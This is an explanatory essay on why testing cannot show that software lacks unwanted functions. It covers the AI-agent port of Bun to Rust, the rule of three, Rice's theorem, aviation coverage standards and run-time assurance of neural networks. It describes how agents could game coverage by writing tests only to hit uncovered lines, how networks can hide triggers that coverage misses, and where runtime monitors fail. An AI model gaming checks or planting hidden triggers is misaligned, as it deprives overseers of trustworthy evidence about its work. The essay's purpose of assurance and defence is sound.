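In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and that mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once to translate the 535,496 lines of Zig. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account isn't disinterested.

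The change added about a million lines, more than anyone could review in the usual way. Sumner relied largely on Bun's existing tests, which are written in a third language and so could run unchanged on either version. On one system they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on six platforms, with none deleted or skipped. At least two copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of code. They were told to find faults, and they saw the change but none of the reasoning behind it. One noticed that the program would have released the same memory twice. When the agents kept making a mistake, Sumner corrected the instructions that produced it and had them redo the work. Sumner also read many of the files side by side in both languages.

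Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, responded a day later. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) is mostly about the project's history and the quality of its code, which Kelley had thought poor before the port. Bau describes the wider argument as a disagreement between Kelley and Sumner over whether testing alone can find the mistakes in a million lines of code that nobody has reviewed.

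Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the port, things that worked before it and broke afterward, although every test had passed. In one, a step needed to update web pages during development sat inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of release versions, so the step was left out too. In another, an agent had left a temporary number in place of a calculation. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The lower limit also exposed an error that the port had copied from the Zig code.

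Nineteen regressions is few for a program of this size, and Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Anthropic began using the port in its coding tool, Claude Code, in June. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy. But the count of 19 includes only regressions that people have found. Later automatic testing with 100 billion generated inputs led to about 15 more proposed fixes in Bun's parsers alone.

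AkitaOnRails (2026), in *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written*, defends the port as serious engineering because Sumner planned it, tried it on three files first, and corrected the process when the agents went wrong. Liu (2026), by contrast, warns that when a strange fault appears under heavy load in six months, the engineer fixing it will face thousands of changes that no person has fully read, in a system that nobody has ever understood.

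That last claim is too strong for a translation. The agents worked file by file and kept the old structure, and Sumner argues that anyone who understands a piece of the Zig code will understand the Rust version. In Naur's terms, the programmers' theory of the program can survive if the new code still matches it. Lockwood's method similarly tied each new piece of code to a function in the original.

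Liu's worry applies better to the code agents have written since, because no earlier Zig file shows what a new feature is for. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* reports that an automated account made 15,800 changes to Bun in one month, while Sumner made 790. It also notes that Sumner had promised the first full release in Rust for 7 July and was still promising it on 17 August. The program passed every test in May but evidently wasn't ready to ship, though the delay may have nothing to do with unread code.

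### Whether people still need to understand the code

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages in which a team hands more of its programming to AI. In the later stages, people stop reviewing the code and instead improve the specification and other information the agent receives. If the result is wrong, they find out what information the agent lacked and provide it next time. Cherny puts Anthropic at the third stage, moving towards the fourth, and reports having personally reached the fourth. The approach depends on automated review and on giving the agent ways to check its own work from end to end. Cherny warns teams not to advance until they have reason to trust those checks.

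One objection to editing only the specification is that it is rarely finished before the code is. While writing code, programmers discover cases nobody thought of and trade speed against security or reliability, and the right choice often depends on details of the design. A person who only edits the specification may never learn that the agent made such a choice. The agent can document its decisions, but it also wrote the code, so its documentation isn't independent evidence.

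Cherny's method depends on mistakes eventually coming to light so that people can correct them. Repeated correction removes mistakes that show up in the results but leaves the others, and an agent working to satisfy the checks may introduce more of these. The problem is worse in research, where people check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. If an agent writes code for an experiment with an error that inflates one method's score, the researchers may adopt the method without looking for the error. If the experiment was meant to show that an AI system is safe, they may learn of the mistake only after releasing the system.

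Reading the code might not catch these mistakes either. Reviewers missed serious flaws in OpenSSL and Log4j, and agents produce code much faster than the volunteers on those projects did. A careful reader would soon fall behind Xeophon alone, at 3,500 lines a day. It is more practical to ask that experts understand the parts that matter most, such as the code that calculates a result or decides who may see private data. But it may be hard to know which parts those are, since the important fault in Xeophon's program was in code about a pony.

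Bau proposes that people review the instrumentation instead, deciding which hidden facts must be right and letting a computer compare them. This takes far less reading than a full review, but a person still has to understand enough to choose the facts. Bau learned from reading the pony code that the missing hit points mattered, and Lockwood had to know enough about NetHack to record them.

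## Why tests cannot show that a function is absent

Lockwood's comparison could catch mistakes only in the facts Lockwood had chosen to record. Most tests record far less, usually just the program's answer. They can give good evidence that a program meets its specification, but very little evidence that it does nothing else.

### Two ways to miss a function

Every test of the leap-year program that saves files triggers the unwanted function, and every test passes because none checks the disk. The tester could add a check for new files, but only after thinking to look for them, and the check would miss a program that sent the questions over a network instead.

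A test can also miss a function if it never triggers it. If the program started saving questions only after someone asked about the year 48,213, a tester watching the disk would still have to try that year to catch it. Requirements give testers little help in finding such inputs, because they describe what the program is for. Nothing in Thompson's two-tone task would have led a tester to try a single pulse. Aviation engineers try to reduce this problem by measuring structural coverage, which reveals code that no requirements-based test has run.

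Testing can show how a very small program responds to every possible input. If the program reads one 32-bit number, a computer testing a million inputs a second would finish in 72 minutes. If it reads two, the test would take about 585,000 years. Even testing every input is enough only if the program keeps no memory of earlier inputs. A program that counted them could change its behaviour at the ten-billionth, after the 32-bit test had ended.

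### Three divided by the number of tests

When there are too many inputs to try, testers take a sample. Suppose they draw each input at random from those the program will meet in use, and the program fails on a fraction p of them. The chance that it passes N tests in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is

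p ≈ 3/N

By the statistical rule of three, 300 tests without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on a program's failure rate. A program that fails more often than that could still pass all 300 by luck, but the chance is below 5%.

Software that controls a machine runs continuously, so engineers count its failures per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat each input as a trial, and such programs often receive 10 to 100 inputs a second. The chance of running for T hours without a failure is then about e^(−λT), where λ is the failure rate per hour. Setting that chance to 5% gives T ≈ 3/λ:

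| Failure rate to rule out | Hours of testing without a failure | Time for one copy running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The last row uses the aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for a civil airliner, which *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes as the most frequently quoted requirement of this kind. A system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. Testing several copies at once divides the time between them, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten.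 Testing ten copies would still take 34,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini get a similar answer from a different starting point. They ask what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after seeing it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Any stronger claim must rest partly on other evidence, such as how the software was developed, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such evidence is usually strong enough.

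Ordinary software contains faults that very rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester with one machine would almost certainly never see any given one of these faults. If 10,000 customers ran the program day and night, that fault would cause an error about twice a year.

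### Where testing is enough, and some attempts to do better

Software that needs to act only occasionally requires much less testing to show that it is reliable. An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers measure its failures per demand. Draft British guidelines from 1991 did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for such software. Supporting that figure takes 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, or three weeks of testing at one a minute. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all of them. For aircraft, as Bishop notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, prior testing can put a bound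 on the rate of unsafe failures, but not a low enough one.

One attempt to improve on testing is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, then have the versions vote on each output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would expect from independent versions, because some inputs are hard for everyone. The language models that Richter and Papadakis tested sometimes repeatedly gave the same wrong behaviour, so asking one model for three versions may add very little. Voting also compares only the outputs that the voter receives, so it would miss a file that all three versions saved.

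Repairing a fault can introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time. When an automated account changes software thousands of times a month, as happened with Bun, no single version builds up a long operating record.

Civil aviation's software standard sets no numerical limit on errors, because no available method gives a trustworthy figure. It relies on good development practice instead. More than thirty years after the 1993 paper, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, still asked what regulators should do about expensive safety analyses that are "so often wrong".

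### What the bound assumes

The rule of three counts only failures that the tester notices. If a program saved a file in every test and the tester didn't notice, the tester would record no failures, and the bound on the failure rate would not limit how often the program saves files.

It also assumes that nobody picked the program because it passed these same tests. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. If a search tries 1,000 such programs, about 49 will pass, and the search can keep one of them. That program's perfect score is no evidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of inputs.

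Held-out tests avoid this, as long as nobody uses their results to choose between candidates. The other remedy is a larger bound. If there are M candidates that each fail on at least a fraction p of inputs, the chance that any of them passes all N tests is at most M(1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that to 5% gives

p ≈ (3 + ln M)/N

For 1,000 candidates the bound is about 10/N, which is manageable. But a search uses the results so far to decide what to try next, so M has to count every program it could have tried. An 1,800-bit string like those in Thompson's experiment has 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible values, which raises the bound to about 1,250/N. Holding the failure rate to 1% would take 125,000 random tests instead of 300.

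All of these calculations also require the test inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs the program will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one setting into a prediction for another. Testers who choose awkward inputs find more faults, but their results no longer measure how often the program will fail for its users. The assumption failed for Ofria's self-copying programs, which had evolved to recognise the test inputs. More tests with those inputs would only have shown them behaving well.

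### Adversaries and rare triggers

Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random. In Heartbleed, OpenSSL leaked memory only when a message stated a false length, and normal software states the true one. Someone who sampled a billion ordinary messages could have found no leaks and correctly concluded that at most about three in a billion such messages caused one. That bound didn't cover messages written by attackers. From April 2014, attackers who knew of the flaw could make a vulnerable server leak memory whenever they liked.

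A commenter on Regehr's 2010 post about evolving software pointed out that the inputs to something like engine valve timing have a fixed distribution, so a program that passes enough random tests will probably also do well in use. With security software, an adversary can study the finished program and choose an input to suit it, so no fixed set of tests of a practical size can represent what the adversary might try.

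Tests can also miss a function that only a rare input triggers. For example, a program might read 20 lower-case letters and behave properly unless they form one particular sequence. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible sequences, so testing them all at a million a second would take hundreds of trillions of years, but someone who knows the sequence can trigger the function on the first attempt.

A search is unlikely to produce a trigger that precise by accident, because the score doesn't reward precision of that kind. Accidental triggers are usually broader, like the single pulse that set off Thompson's circuit, and testing with unusual inputs has a fair chance of exposing them. However, a person can plant a precise trigger on purpose. In readable code, a reviewer might spot the line that compares the input with a secret, but a trained network can have a hidden trigger without any such line.

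### Rice's theorem

Tests on sample inputs leave other inputs unchecked, so it would be useful to have a tool that could read any program and report whether it had an unwanted function. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proved that no tool can do this correctly for every program. The result applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what a program computes rather than how its text looks.

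The proof turns such a tool into a solution to a problem known to have none. For a leap-year program, one unwanted behaviour is answering yes for 2100:

1. Suppose a checker can tell, for any program, whether it answers yes for 2100.
2. Take any program A and any input for it. Write a new program, T, that follows the leap-year rule for every year except 2100. When asked about 2100, T first runs A on that input, and answers yes if A ever finishes.
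3. T answers yes for 2100 exactly when A finishes. The checker's verdict on T therefore reveals whether A finishes or runs forever.
4. No program can work that out in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which reads a program's text, finds out whether that program would finish when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would finish exactly if it didn't finish, which is impossible.

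The same construction works for other properties, with a different behaviour in place of the yes.

Another result in Rice's paper bears even more directly on showing that a function is absent. Among programs that produce whole numbers, a computer can eventually list every one that ever produces a 7, by running all possible programs a little at a time and adding each to the list when its 7 appears. But no procedure can list exactly the programs that never produce a 7, because a program that has produced none after a year might still produce one later. A computer can therefore confirm that a function is present by running the program until the function appears, but no method can confirm absence for every program that lacks the function.

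Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that gives a correct answer for every program, so people can still prove things about particular programs. Rice remarks that special methods will exist for particular functions. For example, anyone can read a three-line leap-year program and show that it returns "no" for 2100. A tool can also leave hard cases undecided, or reject every program it can't show to be safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones. Programmers can write in a restricted form that is easy to check, such as one without loops that might run forever, or supply a proof with the program. They can also run the program without access to files or networks, which blocks many unwanted functions without anyone having to find them.

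The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so checking them all is practical only for very small systems or with methods that can handle huge numbers of states at once.

Remmelt Ellen makes a related argument about prediction in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*. A reader can see what a simple if-else statement will do, but when a program feeds its outputs back in as inputs, running it may be the only way to learn the result. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data into a short code, are an example. Ellen thinks most programs are partly like this. Ellen also argues that a fully autonomous AI, one that maintains and replaces its own hardware, could not be controlled for long, partly because constraints strong enough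 to make its behaviour predictable would also limit its ability to adapt. One commenter found this trade-off intuitively sensible, but replied that the existence of a limit doesn't show that it falls at a level that matters.

The reply also applies to ordinary programs. Nobody can predict the output of a good hash function without calculating it, yet a programmer can read the code and establish that the output has a fixed length and that the function never opens a file. Many questions about unwanted functions concern general properties like these rather than exact outputs. Ellen accepts that people can determine some regular properties in advance, so the disagreement is about how many of the important ones they can determine.

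### When may software evolve?

Regehr's post proposed, as a practical rule, allowing software to evolve if people can treat it as a black box and verify from outside that it is correct, but not if it contains program logic that people have to understand, analyse and maintain. Regehr had first considered allowing evolution only in non-critical software, but rejected the idea because some parts of a car's engine software could safely evolve, while some unimportant programs should not.

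Chung-chieh objected that the key terms were vague, because whether someone can verify a program from outside depends on which methods of verification are allowed. Regehr wasn't troubled and answered that software maintenance takes good taste anyway. But the objection matters here, because many people now treat passing tests as verification from outside. Another commenter warned that evolving software against tests moves responsibility from whoever writes the code to whoever writes the tests.

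Regehr's examples are safer than some cases the rule's wording would allow. Valve timings and the size of a video player's buffer are numbers that go into a fixed place in a program somebody else wrote. A bad number can make an engine run poorly, but it can't open a network connection. In the comments, Regehr added the solution to a SAT puzzle, which is a set of true and false values that satisfies a long logical formula. Checking the values is quick and complete, even when finding them is very hard. These cases leave little or no room for an extra function, whatever search produced the answer.

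An evolved program has much more room for unintended functionality. Passing the tests is evidence that it is correct on inputs like those tested, but gives almost no evidence of Innocuity, the absence of harmful extra functionality. Regehr also said in the comments that evolving a patch would be fine if people could test the software exhaustively, but doubted that this would help much in practice. Even exhaustive tests would have to check the program's effects as well as its answers.

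Chung-chieh suggested that the software could better meet the rule by printing each program with a short proof of its correctness. The search could then use any amount of randomness, since a separate checker would accept only programs whose proofs held. CryptOpt, which searches for fast cryptographic code, similarly pairs its search with a formal check of the result.

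## How aviation looks for functions nobody required

Tests alone can't rule out extra functions, so aviation engineers also link each part of the program to a requirement and use coverage measurements to find parts that have none. The rules are in DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA, which its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the standard as a way to get airborne software approved. This method works on code that people can read, but it reveals almost nothing about what a neural network has learned.

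DO-178C demands more evidence where a failure would do more harm:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |

### From requirement to code and back

Suppose engineers are writing the leap-year program for an aircraft computer. They break the rule down into requirements detailed enough to program from, then record which code implements which requirement. With these records, they can trace each requirement to its code to check whether anything is missing, and trace the code back to the requirements to look for anything nobody asked for.

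Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If the program contains a branch that starts saving questions when the year is 48,213, tests for 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 never enter it. The coverage tool reports that branch as not run, and an engineer has to determine whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

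This only works if the tests come from the requirements. A tester who looked up the uncovered line and wrote a test for 48,213 just to run that line would get complete coverage, and the warning would disappear. A coding agent told to raise coverage could easily do the same.

The *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Handbook* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), written at Boeing for the FAA, explains why engineers need both requirements-based tests and structural coverage. It concerns DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard. Tests written from requirements generally reveal a requirement that nobody implemented but miss a function that nobody specified. Structural coverage generally reveals the unspecified function but misses the unimplemented requirement.

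Coverage analysis could not have flagged the missing length check that caused Heartbleed, because it only examines code that exists, but a test of the requirement for that check would have failed. Log4Shell would have been harder to find with either method, because the lookup code traced to a feature request and tests of that feature would have run it.

### Dead and deactivated code

Dead code is code that remains in a program because of a development mistake, traces to no requirement, and cannot run in any configuration used in operation. An example is a calculation placed after an instruction that always exits the function. Engineers must remove dead code because a later change could make it reachable, and they must work out whether the removal requires new tests.

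The branch for the year 48,213 isn't dead code in this sense, because it would run if the program were given that year. DO-178C has a broader term, extraneous code, for any code that doesn't trace to a requirement, and engineers must remove that too. In this respect the standard is stricter than Innocuity, which allows parts that nobody required if they do no unacceptable harm.

Deactivated code does trace to a requirement, and engineers leave it in on purpose. Some of it, such as the unused part of a library, should never run on the aircraft, and engineers must show by analysis and testing that it can't run by accident. Other deactivated code runs only in certain configurations, for example when an airline has bought an optional instrument, and engineers must test it in those configurations.

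An aircraft maker that wanted Log4j only for plain logging would have had to treat the lookup feature as deactivated code. Someone would then have had to ask whether text in a log message could trigger a lookup, a question nobody raised in 2013.

### Triggers inside a condition

The hidden branch was easy to find because it had lines of its own. A trigger can also be inside a condition on a line that ordinary tests run. Level A software therefore has to meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a yes-or-no expression that controls what the program does next, and its conditions are the simple yes-or-no parts that make it up. Under MC/DC, tests must make the decision and each of its conditions come out both yes and no, and must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

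Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it brake after landing, may open only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Three tests are enough:

| Test | Wheels on the ground | Throttle at idle | Reversers may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, so they show that the wheels affect the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the throttle. At Level B, test 1 plus a test in which both conditions are false would be enough. Those two tests would pass even if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and", whereas test 2 would expose the mistake.

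Now suppose the decision also contains "or the maintenance code is 48213". All three tests still pass. They run every statement and produce both outcomes, so coverage is complete for levels B and C. It is incomplete for level A, because no test has shown that the maintenance code can change the outcome. That would take a test in which someone enters the code while the aircraft is in the air or the throttle is open. No requirement calls for such a test, so an engineer has to ask why the condition exists. At levels B and C, someone would have to notice the condition while tracing the code.

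### What coverage misses in readable code

Coverage shows that a line ran, but not whether anyone wanted its effects. If the leap-year program saves every question from the start, every test runs the saving code and coverage is complete. The only sign of a problem is that the saving code isn't linked to a requirement, and a reviewer will catch this only by checking the links and not inventing the missing one.

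The same applies to code written by agents. One of the published NetHack games ran Xeophon's special case for a saddled pony, so a coverage check would have shown nothing unusual. A reviewer tracing the code to a requirement about how monsters fight could have seen that the special case doesn't meet it, but would have had about 130,000 lines to trace.

Compilers make verification harder because they add instructions that don't appear in the source code. In object-oriented languages, for example, a compiler may build a table that determines which version of a function runs. Chilenski and Kurtz point out that measuring coverage of the source code can't show whether the tests exercised the whole table. Requirements, design, source code and machine code can be inconsistent in many ways. For most of these, Chilenski and Kurtz found that no form of coverage analysis was guaranteed to expose the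 fault.

### The same trigger in a neural network

A neural network can react to a single input without having a branch for it. Many networks are built from units that output a number if it is positive and zero otherwise, written here as r(z). Three of them can detect the year 48,213:

t = r(x − 48,212) − 2 × r(x − 48,213) + r(x − 48,214)

| Year x | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
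| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 48,213 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 1,788 | 1,787 | 1,786 | 0 |

The result is 1 for the year 48,213 and 0 for every other whole-number year. The rest of the network could use this result to reverse its answer for that one year.

The software that runs the network does the same multiplications and additions for every year, so no line of code is specific to the trigger. A test of the year 2024 runs every layer. An engineer could set a stricter target, that each unit must output a positive number in at least one test, but the year 50,000 meets that target for all three units without setting off the trigger.

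Anyone who looked closely at these three units could work out what they do. But a trained network may spread a function over many units that also do required work, as Thompson's circuit used the same cells to respond to tones and to single pulses. Accidental functions usually have broader triggers than this one, but coverage would not reveal them either.

Darren Cofer of the aerospace company Collins makes a general case against using coverage on neural networks in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). He argues that full coverage is too easy to reach and cannot reveal unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can be enough to reach 100% coverage.

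Traceability fails for a related reason. No single weight in a network implements a clause of the leap-year rule, as the line containing 400 does in the written program. Engineers can still apply DO-178C to the code that does the arithmetic, but that code could be the same for a network that recognises runways and one that recognises birds. The two networks differ in their weights, which come from the training data.

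### Evidence about data and inputs

Regulators and engineers have turned to the training and test data instead. They define the network's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is supposed to work, and then try to show that the data represent it well. Cofer identifies three places to look for unintended behaviour: between the training examples, in the network's response to small disturbances around them, and near the edge of the domain.

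Testing every possible combination of inputs can work very well for a network with a few numerical inputs. Three inputs that can each take 100 values give only a million combinations. Cofer also suggests rounding each input to a value in the training data, so that the network never receives anything new. Neither method is practical for images. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. In 2023 Cofer thought that simple networks could be approved even for critical uses, given a strong enough case that they did nothing unintended. He thought complex ones could not yet meet the objectives.

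According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has used a narrower definition, under which a network's behaviour is unintended only when the input is outside the operational design domain. If the leap-year network's domain ends at the year 9999, its wrong answer for the year 48,213 is unintended behaviour, and an ordinary input check can reject that year before it reaches the network. If the domain runs to 100,000, the same wrong answer counts as intended behaviour. The FAA would also expect figures for the network's error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, but one wrong year in 100,000 barely changes the average error, and a sensitivity test could reveal it only by including that year or one of its neighbours.

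An early agreement between Collins and the FAA avoided the hardest part of the problem. It covers a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs more computation. Collins described the network's design and operating domain, documented the training data and submitted test results, and the FAA accepted this kind of evidence as a way to show compliance. The network is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations. Cofer noted in a 2023 presentation that engineers test level D software against its requirements as a black box, and that nothing in the process addresses unintended functions. That is reasonable when the pilot can ignore the output, but it leaves open how to handle a network that steers the aircraft.

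### An argument for a runway-alignment network

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried to build such an argument at the highest level of criticality. The FAA published their report in July 2026, but it isn't FAA policy. The team, most of them at GE, imagined a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway, neural networks estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the flight management system and autopilot steer.

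The argument uses the three Overarching Properties. Innocuity was the difficult one, because engineers can't always divide a network into parts and trace them to requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore reasoned from the possible harm:

1. List every way in which the network's behaviour could contribute to a dangerous failure.
2. For each one, write a requirement that deals with it, either for the network or for a component that uses its output.
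3. If every failure on the list has such a requirement, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

Some of these requirements apply to the data. For example, developers must vary the training images in all the known, non-malicious ways that could affect the network's output. Another requirement applies to the flight management system, which must announce a failure if the position estimates from all three sources disagree for ten cycles in a row. This is needed because a network can process an ordinary image incorrectly and cannot detect its own error.

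The third step follows only if the list is complete, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is hard to prove for a system operating in the real world. Their method deals with unknown functions only if someone has thought of the failures they would cause. For example, an engineer who has listed "wrong sideways position" doesn't need to know which shadow or paint mark might cause it.

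The rule about disagreement also fails if all three networks make the same mistake, because they then agree and the system announces nothing. Networks trained on similar data could well share mistakes, as the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Paul and colleagues offer the three sources only as a simple illustration, and say that several hard questions must be answered before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments.

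### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also supervise an unexplained component in flight. In run-time assurance, a simpler monitor checks the learned component's outputs and hands control to a backup if they look unsafe. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup by conventional methods, so the safety argument no longer depends on knowing everything the learned component might do. In guidance for NASA, Brat and Pai make separate recommendations for the monitor, the backup and how they fit into the aircraft.

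Cofer describes a demonstration with a test aircraft and a second aircraft playing the intruder. It worked as follows:

1. The test aircraft picked up the intruder's position from its radio broadcasts, and a detection system raised an alert.
2. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way to avoid it.
3. The monitor predicted the intruder's path, and the test aircraft's path under each plan.
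4. It assessed whether the aircraft would stay far enough apart, and selected the network's plan or the backup's.

The scenarios included encounters from various angles and a moving patch of bad weather. In one, the team installed a deliberately defective network. This is a good test because the monitor is supposed to work without information about what is wrong with the network.

This gives run-time assurance an advantage over testing. A tester has to find the input that sets off an unwanted function, while a monitor checks every plan the network produces in flight. If a hidden function makes the network steer towards another aircraft, the monitor can reject the plan even if nobody has found the trigger.

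But the monitor checks only the properties that someone listed. A monitor that checks the distance to other aircraft would allow a plan that kept well clear of the intruder but entered forbidden airspace. The engineers could add airspace to the list, and then fuel, terrain and passenger comfort, but someone has to think of each one.

The monitor also has to predict correctly and intervene while the backup can still avoid a collision. If it intervenes too readily, it will replace good plans as well as bad ones. It also needs a simple way to recognise a bad output. Checking the distance between two predicted paths is fairly easy, but it is harder to check whether a network has correctly located a runway in a photograph. If a simple program could do that reliably, the aircraft would have less need for the network.

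### Where the rules stand

Since 2019 a joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International has been working on guidance for machine learning in aviation. Its main standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was planned for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Agreement has been slow, and the first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments.

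SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, describes how the standard would limit unintended behaviour. Developers would follow a controlled process for choosing data, training the network and checking the result. The first edition would cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It would also exclude any use above level C, so it would not cover the networks whose unintended functions could do the most damage.

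The FAA is concerned that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished network. This objection is reasonable for unintended functions, because a careful process makes mistakes less likely but doesn't reveal what a particular network learned. Evaluating the finished network wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because it has the same limits as any test. EASA has been more concerned about the timetable, since it wanted the standard to support its own rules.

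Those rules are also unfinished. EASA's 2024 guidance lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the agency's main challenges. Its central idea is learning assurance, which means planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs well enough on new inputs. Applicants must provide measurable limits on how far performance could fall on inputs outside the training data. EASA also said it would not at first accept machine-learning components at levels A or B.

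In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft of further guidance (EASA, 2026) that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to operations with no person present. Comments closed in August. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft treats the declared operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can show that an output occurred under conditions the system was meant to handle, even though they can't link it to a rule that someone wrote.

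Checking that an output falls inside the declared domain is much weaker than tracing a line of code to a requirement. The trace gives the line a stated purpose, but an output inside the domain may still come from a function nobody wanted. The domain check also takes work to establish. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies a remaining difficulty in connecting the operating domain of the whole system to the narrower domains of its AI component and the networks inside it.

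The FAA, by contrast, has been learning from individual projects such as the altitude adviser before writing general rules. In June 2026 it published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a three-year project. The report assesses run-time assurance and contingency management (planned responses to things that go wrong). Both techniques can contain the effects of an unintended function even if nobody found it beforehand. The report also recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

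So part of the search for such functions will continue after approval. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants how they will detect and manage unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. Aircraft software has always needed some monitoring in service, but monitoring matters more for a network because the checks before approval can't show which of its functions nobody required.

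## What formal proof settles and what it leaves open

A test or a run-time monitor checks one input at a time. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property on every input, including rare triggers such as the year 48,213. Rice's theorem still allows such proofs for particular programs. But a proof rules out only behavior that violates the stated property, and a program can satisfy some properties while having many extra functions.

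### "At least this" and "exactly this"

One form of specification sets a condition on the output:

for every x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

Here f(x) is the program's output for input x, P describes the inputs the program must handle, and Q describes what has to be true of the output. This amounts to "at least this". The other form amounts to "exactly this":

for every x: f(x) = g(x)

where g is a reference function that people already trust.

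For the leap-year program, P might be that the year lies between 1583 and 9999, and Q that the program answers yes only if the year is divisible by 4. The reference g would be the full rule, for all years. Four programs show the difference:

| Program | "At least this" | "Exactly this" |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the full rule | Passes | Passes |
| Always answers no | Passes | Fails for 2024 |
| Follows the full rule, but answers 48,213 with a stored password | Passes | Fails for 48,213 |
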